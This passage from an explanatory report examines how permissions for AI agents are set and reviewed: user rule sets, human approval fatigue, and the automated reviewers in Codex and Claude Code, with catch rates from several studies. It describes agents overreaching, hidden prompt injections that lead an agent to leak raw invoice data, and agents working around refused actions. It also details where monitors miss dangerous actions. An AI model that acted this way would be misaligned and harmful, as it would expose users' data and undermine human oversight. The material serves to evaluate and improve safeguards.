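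How much of the overreach was harmful is also debatable, because Yan counts any action that the assigned tasks did not call for, even if the participant was glad of it. Almost everybody in all three groups approved the call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful. The gap remains when that call is excluded, with participants approving 61% of the overreach prompts under their own rules and 32% when they had to review each action. The rule-writers also accepted 17 of 23 requests to read private messages, which is harder to see as helpful.

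The study used no real money or messages, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among the participants who were randomly assigned, although only 16 of them had written rules.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the rules work. The number of "ask" settings may be a better guide, because the outcome of each one depends on how the user answers later.

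### A rule set tested on six requests

More specific rules might let people settle more decisions in advance. Suppose a user gives an agent access to email, a calendar and shopping accounts, and writes the following rules. The agent has to ask if no rule fits, and the stricter rule applies if two conflict.

| | Allow | Ask | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read; write drafts; reply to people in the address book | Write to anyone else | Delete permanently |
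| Calendar | Read; add or move the user's own events | Change events that involve other people | Share the calendar |
| Shopping | Search; buy from two named shops, up to $30 an order and $80 a week | Make any other purchase | Start a subscription |

In one week the agent wants to do six things:

| What the agent wants to do | Result | Would the user want this result? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a friend, after checking the calendar, that Friday's dinner is still on | Allowed | Yes |
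| Reorder coffee for $18 from a named shop | Allowed | Yes |
| Buy party supplies from the named shops in three orders of $28, $27 and $29 | Two orders allowed; the agent asks about the third | Yes |
| Buy $140 headphones that the user has been looking for | The agent asks | Yes, if the user checks the details |
| Accept a free box from a meal-kit company that then charges $60 a month | Forbidden | Yes |
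| Answer the user's manager, who has asked about Tuesday's absence, by mentioning a hospital appointment from the calendar | Allowed | No |

The party supplies show why the weekly limit is necessary. Each order is under $30, so a per-order limit alone would let the agent place any number of them. With the coffee, the third order would bring the week's total to $102, so the agent has to ask. The agent can still spend up to $80 a week without asking, or $4,160 a year, which may be more than the user had in mind when setting the weekly limit.

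A spending limit alone would also have allowed the meal kit, because the first box is free. The ban on subscriptions blocks it only if the offer is recognised as a subscription. Software can compare a price with a limit quite reliably, but a model may have to interpret small print to work out the terms of a free trial.

The reply to the manager breaks no rule. The user reasonably allowed the agent to read the calendar and to answer people in the address book. Together, these permissions let it pass on medical information, much as Muse disclosed its user's address to a stranger. The email rule restricts only the recipients of a message, not its contents.

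The user could require approval for every reply, but this would bring back many of the prompts that the rules were meant to remove. A more precise solution, used by some of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, is to label data as private or public and prevent private data from reaching public destinations. A private label on the hospital appointment could keep it out of an email to the manager, although someone would have to apply the label. It may be easier to keep medical appointments in a separate calendar that the agent can't read.

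### How rules become too broad

People often add a rule just after a prompt has interrupted something harmless. They have one case in mind, but the rule will apply to cases they haven't thought of.

By default, Codex can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run commands inside that boundary, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Any other action needs the user's approval, and it is often a mundane network request or a simple Python script. Users can write exceptions into a rules file.

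A programmer who has approved a dozen harmless scripts might therefore allow every command that begins with "python". That rule would also cover a script that deletes a folder of photographs or uploads saved passwords, because it checks only the first word of the command, not the program that Python runs. Codex can write that program itself, so allowing this one tool lets it do almost anything.

A safer exception would name one script, stored where the agent can't edit it. If the agent can rewrite the script, the narrower rule offers little more protection than the broad one.

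A default that asks about too many harmless actions can leave a user with less protection than a slightly looser one that they would have kept. Trębacz and colleagues report that strict defaults frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. Some users respond by switching to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules.

Users of personal agents can make the same mistake with "always allow". Depending on how the product words the saved rule, it may cover every later message to one colleague or every message of any kind. Yan cites tests of Janus, a research system that turns single decisions into broader rules. In those tests, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. Another system, Conleash, reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set limits on the details of the request.

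Rules can also last too long. Michael and Roesner found that a new Claude Cowork session started without the folder permissions from earlier ones, but a reopened session kept its permissions, which could not be withdrawn within the app. If a product allows it, a rule written for one trip should expire when the trip ends, because few people will remember to remove it.

### Predicting what the user would decide

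Some researchers hope to spare users most of this work by predicting their decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in situations involving areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their system predicts a person's next decision by using a language model to find patterns in that person's earlier choices. It also draws on the choices of people with similar preferences through collaborative filtering, a technique online shops use for recommendations.

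The predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history of a person's decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. When the system made only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the remaining decisions had no prediction.

At 85.1% accuracy, an agent that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three of them wrong. Wrongly sharing data is usually worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can still supply a date of birth but can't take back a diagnosis. It would therefore make sense to use predictions for data that would do little harm if shared, and to keep fixed rules for the rest. Wu and colleagues studied only access to data, so their figures don't show how well a system could predict whether someone wants an email sent or a purchase made.

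Such a system can only learn from people's choices, which are not always consistent. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle actions like the ones they would later see. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" to an overreach action but later received a prompt about it because their rule for the category was "ask". They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, or they may have clicked without much thought, but a system that learned only from approvals would treat both as permission for next time.

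Yan suggests that the system propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After the user approves several messages to the same person, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

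## Approving actions one at a time: what human reviewers catch

When an action falls under an "ask" rule, the user gets an approval prompt. To answer it well, the user has to understand the action, foresee its consequences and compare them with what they wanted. This is easy enough when an agent wants to order a $140 pair of headphones, because the main consequence is buying that item at that price. Even an attentive expert can struggle to judge many other actions.

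Coding agents usually display the command they want to run, but its effect may be far from obvious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result, and the user had to work out that it would only replace one word. Shorter commands can be even harder to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

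A reviewer may also need to know about earlier steps to judge whether an action matches what the user wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

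Even careful people may disagree about whether an action is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had reviewers judge the riskiness of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions they block, therefore depends partly on who decides which actions are dangerous.

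### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tried to measure how often reviewers catch commands whose danger is not in dispute. Its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The article describes them as professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, describes them as developers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

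Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a "clearly dangerous" command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic's article does not reproduce the commands.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. In a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by about two percentage points either way. (An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, a result that the next section examines.)

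Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it can't be the main reason the overall catch rate is so low, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. The decline could also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

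Reviewers may also miss problems because they are concentrating on the task. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. One participant said they had been "more focused on solving problems". Technical expertise didn't seem to help, since 6.8% of domain professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other users. The participants were judging an agent's work and had no approval prompts to answer, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Still, someone absorbed in a coding task may see a prompt mainly as an obstacle to finishing it.

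People did much better in Yan's simulated day, blocking about 60% of the overreach when they had to approve every action. But seven of their 18 plainly worded prompts were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The studies also tested different failures, since buying unrequested travel insurance is far less serious than running a destructive command. If an agent rarely misbehaves, its user is more like Anthropic's testers, seeing long runs of harmless requests with little reason to expect a harmful one.

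### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. A user who blocks all ten, and also turns down 20 harmless actions, approves 97%. A user who lets all ten through and turns down 30 harmless actions approves 97% as well. In general, if d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the user blocks), then

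approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f.

When d is very small, c barely affects the result. Researchers can measure the catch rate only if they know which actions are dangerous, so Anthropic had to plant them.

The figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. People who clicked without reading would not reject that many, so many users must be reading the plans. That doesn't mean they are good at spotting danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way. A plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command.

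The 97% also leaves out decisions that users no longer make. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. If the users most irritated by prompts are the most likely to switch them off, those who still answer prompts may be more patient than average.

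### How far the tester study can be trusted

The testers were working in a vendor's test environment rather than with their own files. They might reasonably have assumed that nothing there could be harmed, and approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. Anthropic published the study in the same article that announced an automated reviewer would replace manual approval by default, and the testers' poor score helped justify that decision. The article doesn't reproduce the commands, so outsiders can't check how obvious the danger was. It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers.

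Some of this matters less than it might seem. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, although they may have assumed that only their coding counted. Even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often when protecting their own files, they would still catch only about 41% of them.

People let serious harm through even when their own systems are at stake. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions and had a model grade them, so this is not the rate in ordinary use.

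Researchers with no stake in Anthropic's decision have found similar weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. The user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (some involved both). Many of the reports describe people losing their own work. The collection can't show how often users catch harmful actions, because people seldom post about a prompt they correctly refused.

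*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers would find mistakes in an agent's finished code. The researchers gave 36 programmers six tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants had been warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

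A visible failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. The numbers are small, but if one faultless task can reverse the effect of a failure, an approval prompt that follows dozens of harmless ones is unlikely to get much scrutiny.

Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that people cannot usefully approve an agent's actions every few steps. When he called for more independent confirmation, he was referring to Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The 13.6% figure may not hold exactly for other people and other prompts, but Anthropic is not the only source of evidence that reviewers miss a great deal.

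### How software practitioners decide

To learn what goes through people's minds at a prompt, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed another 115. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could give more than one answer about how they handle requests:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
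|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Survey respondents probably overstate how careful they are, and even those who read a command carefully may not understand it. A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

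Of the respondents, 76.6% check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when the request is unexpected. These shortcuts are sensible, but they wouldn't help with report.csv, because the user expects the agent to send a file to the auditor and sending it deletes nothing.

Some users refuse certain kinds of access outright instead of judging each request. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out administrator rights. People who use Muse or a Dot to manage their mail have to grant email access at the outset. This difference may have less to do with caution than with the job, since a coding agent can usually work without reading anyone's email.

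A reviewer who refuses a request may not know whether the agent has respected the refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Practitioners also differ in how closely they watch an agent between prompts. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect it while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. They watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% watch less closely once an agent has proved reliable. Some 42.1% sometimes skip the explanations that agents display because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much to read. Users of an always-on agent can't use the most common method, interrupting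 or redirecting it, while they are asleep or too busy to watch it.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang and Chen (2025) found that human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative web designs but also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and should not count as a lasting preference. This is another reason to be wary of systems that learn permissions from past approvals. The survey figures may also overrepresent people with strong views about permissions, because the participants were volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media.

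### Showing consequences in plain terms

Direct experimental evidence shows that better prompts can reduce the number of mistakes. Hossain and colleagues assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four prompt designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
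| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last design showed the user's restriction, "summary totals only", and a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether this broke the restriction, so the volunteer still had to decide.

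Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance (an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). The redesigned prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each design.

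Telling users an action's consequence would help them less if the information were wrong. The researchers' software has to work out where each file came from, and in a separate test it flagged 107 of 120 violations. For the other 13, it either raised no alarm or reported that the answer was unknown. A confident but mistaken statement might reassure users more than a vague prompt would.

Participants also had good reason to be suspicious, since half the proposals were unsafe. The clearer prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly 28 minutes, and few people would keep that up every day, so clearer prompts are practical only when there are few of them.

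### Asking less often, and making refusal useful

Additional prompts can make a user less safe if they use up enough attention. Turan compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers 500. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day. If the second guard refers all ten among its 500 prompts, and a tired user catches 5% of them, an average of 9.5 get through. If the first guard refers only three of the ten, but the user is alert enough to catch half of them, an average of 8.5 get through. The numbers are invented, apart from the 5%, which is the catch rate late in Anthropic's sessions.

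The idea that fewer prompts would restore that attention is mostly an inference. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests they would, but none of these studies varied only the number of prompts. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because people who saw only 10 prompts, after an AI model had handled the rest, blocked no more overreach than those who saw all 18. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or people may trust the remaining requests more when they know a model has already screened the agent's actions.

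The evidence is better for warnings that appear only when something looks wrong. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 25% of people noticed a problem when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious moment, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only the opening notice. Three-quarters still missed the problem, and such an alert depends on software that can recognise a suspicious moment.

Another way to ask less often is to let the agent work on provisional changes and have the user review them together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond fewer times. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how many bad changes people would notice in the final review. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads something secret, because the user can't undo a disclosure.

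Refusing also has to be a realistic option. If a refusal halts the task, a user with a deadline has a strong reason to approve. If the agent instead tries another route to the same result, the refusal may achieve nothing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For a personal agent, useful alternatives might include editing a message before sending it, saving it as a draft or postponing it until the morning. None of these studies compared prompts with and without such alternatives, so the benefit is inferred from how people describe their decisions.

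For reversible actions, Yan suggests that the agent instead go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. This saves the user a click, but someone who isn't looking at the screen will in effect approve everything. The countdown would suit moving a file much better than sending an email.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

With Plan Mode in Claude Code, the user reviews one plan, and can edit it, before approving it and letting the work start. Anthropic says it introduced the feature because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts and tend to most want a say in the overall strategy. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described a similar approach, which the researchers call co-planning. The developer and the agent agree on the main requirements first, because an agent left entirely alone often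 fills gaps in its instructions wrongly.

A plan avoids several problems with single prompts. The user reads it before becoming absorbed in the work, it describes intentions in ordinary language, and the user can change it as well as accept or refuse it. The measured 39% rejection rate is evidence that people engage with plans. It is only an inference that they catch more danger this way, because nobody has yet tested this by hiding a dangerous step in 1,053 plans.

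*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study in which people could add, edit and split the steps of an agent's plan before it acted, points out that a high-quality plan may still be incorrect. The agent can also make mistakes while carrying out the plan. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish a 30-step task without a mistake only about 21% of the time. A user who checks only the final result may then have to repeat all 30 steps, but also checking after every tenth step limits the repetition to ten.

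*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a more refined version of this idea. Its model places checkpoints by weighing the time it takes to confirm a step against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the work that followed. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured convenience and the repair of ordinary mistakes, but did not test whether people would stop an action whose damage they couldn't repair.

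For that kind of action, approving the plan is not enough. The user with the invoices would have approved "send the auditor the summary totals" because they wanted exactly that, and the agent read the vendor's note only afterwards. To stop the raw rows from leaving, the user would need another approval prompt, just before the email went out, that described what was in the attachment.

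## Handing approvals to a second model

An automated reviewer can immediately answer a 3 a.m. approval prompt that would otherwise wait until the user wakes up, and it checks the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. But if it wrongly approves an action, the user sees no prompt and may never find out.

Automated review is now the default for many users. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its version, the starting mode for Claude Code on three plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, many of whose users have never written code. OpenAI's Codex sends approval prompts to the user unless the user chooses Auto-review.

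### How Codex's Auto-review works

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, changes who answers an approval prompt but not which actions need one. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation and Trębacz and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Inside its sandbox, the agent reads files, edits those in a chosen folder and runs local commands without review.
2. The agent asks to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contacting a website, editing a file elsewhere or using a connector tool that requires approval.
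3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, which is another Codex agent. The reviewer gets a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does.
4. The reviewer weighs what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI designed it to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking passwords or deleting data. It can allow a risky action that the user explicitly requested.
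5. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex passes the reason to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent has to find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user.
6. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

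OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, but it could still miss some of the same problems as the agent because both are models from the same company.

### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI:

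| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took 33 seconds per prompt when the prompts were clearest, and at that rate answering all 720 would take more than six and a half hours. With Auto-review, the user gets three prompts, which take less than two minutes. The proportions vary with the work and with how tightly the user restricts the sandbox.

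The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, but a high approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through, which is also true of human reviewers. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This is good evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks actions people would approve, but weaker evidence of safety, because people approve nearly everything.

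Nearly 93% of the actions had no reviewer, so their safety depended on the sandbox. If the chosen folder holds the only copy of someone's thesis, the agent can ruin it without triggering a review.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code relies less on a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode applies the user's standing rules first, so a "forbid" rule blocks an action and an "ask" rule still prompts the user. It sets aside very broad "allow" rules, such as one covering every Python command. File reads and most edits within the working folder then go ahead automatically. Almost everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

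The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action. Most actions pass the quick check, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests it issues). Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier that the user had already approved something. It also withholds the results of tool calls, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

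The invoice case from the previous section shows the trade-off between the two designs. Claude Code's classifier would receive the command that created report.csv and the user's instruction to send only summary totals. It would not receive the vendor's note, so the hidden instructions couldn't influence it. But if the command didn't show which rows went into the file, the classifier might be unable to detect a problem. Auto-review could check the relevant tool results, which might expose the problem but might also include the attacker's text.

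When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. In one example, Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. In an unattended run with no way to prompt anyone, the action stays blocked and Claude carries on with other work.

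Users can also override some blocks by asking specifically for the blocked action. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code. The request "force-push this branch" authorises one, but "clean up the repo" is too general. Other blocks, including the one on sending private data to outsiders, apply no matter what the user requests.

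Limits typed into the chat are less secure. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation before each decision, because auto mode doesn't save it as a rule. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so an agent that has been running for hours may lose the message and the limit with it. Anthropic therefore recommends a "forbid" rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

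Personal agents have similar reviewers. Claude Duet uses the same one as Claude Code, and OpenAI's Dots go through a separate check before they act, in addition to any Custom Rules. The error rates below come from coding agents, so they may not apply to Claude Duet or Dots.

### What the companies measured

The companies tested their reviewers on several kinds of dangerous action:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Catch rate |
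|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Invented cases of overreach | 90.3% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 99.3% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 83% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 94.3% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 commands also shown to human testers | 89% |

Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The 99.3% covers attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. They say most of the extra misses were cases the reviewer rated too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings. If so, the lower figure reflects disagreement about what counts as dangerous as well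 as mistakes.

The March results for auto mode are now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules. They remain useful because they include real overreach by Claude, and because Anthropic published the results of each stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

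The second stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions that the quick check had rightly flagged. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number". The test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out overreach that nobody noticed.

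In the August study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 143. This comparison involves the same commands and possible conflict of interest as before, but the gap is so large that it is hard to dismiss. The classifier's catch rate also stayed level throughout the sessions, while the testers' fell.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding an ordinary human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have achieved almost nothing against obvious dangers of this kind.

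Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among the flagged sessions from May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also helped improve the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

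### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Even an accurate reviewer may be wrong about most of the actions it blocks, because so few of an agent's actions are dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions blocks 89 of them. If it also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it blocks about 400 of the other 99,900. Only 89 of its 489 blocks, or about 18%, are justified.

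If d is the share of actions that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are justified = dc / (dc + (1 − d)f).

The two rates come from different tests. The 89% is from the August study, while the 0.4% is from 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's employees, reported in March. The 18% therefore illustrates the effect of rare danger and is not a measurement of auto mode. The result also depends heavily on how rare danger is:

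| Dangerous actions | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

Raising the catch rate hardly changes the share of blocks that are justified. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that share is 18%, and catching every dangerous action would raise it only to 20%. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 31%. This is why the second stage of auto mode is worth having despite the dangerous actions it lets through. With the quick check alone, about 1% of blocks would be justified, and the agent would constantly look for ways around blocks on harmless actions.

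A mistaken block usually does little harm because the agent tries something else, but blocks become a problem if the user has to deal with them. Claude Code lists recently refused actions, and the user can retry any of them with manual approval. If four out of five are harmless, the user may get used to retrying whatever appears there, including the dangerous one. That would bring back the approval fatigue this part of the system was designed to avoid.

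Mistakes among the approved actions would be even harder to find. In the same example, the reviewer approves 11 dangerous actions along with about 99,500 harmless ones, so someone checking approved actions at random would have to read about 9,000, on average, to find one that should have been blocked.

### Clear dangers and unclear permission

Some actions, such as sending a file of passwords to an unknown website, are dangerous whatever the user wanted, and a reviewer can often recognise them from the command. But a command to delete old test files can look the same whether the user wanted them deleted or they belong to a colleague. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

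In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They attribute the high rate to the difference between these tasks and ordinary use.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why reviewers do so badly on such requests. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third tool, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The test's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers added the missing restriction to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

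They did the same with all 143 actions that broke the answer key, giving the reviewers each action with and without a sentence setting out what the agent could touch:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

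With the original requests, all three reviewers blocked a smaller share of the forbidden actions than of the permitted ones. In the decisions first recorded while the agents were working, the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the two shares for any reviewer. In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result, so the reviewer could only guess. The percentages for Claude Code are also quite unstable because they rest on 24 forbidden actions. Its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests.

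It is fair to count many of these as the reviewer's mistakes, even though nobody had given it the rule. Without knowing whose files they are, a cautious reviewer can still see that the user never clearly authorised deleting them. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked many of these actions.

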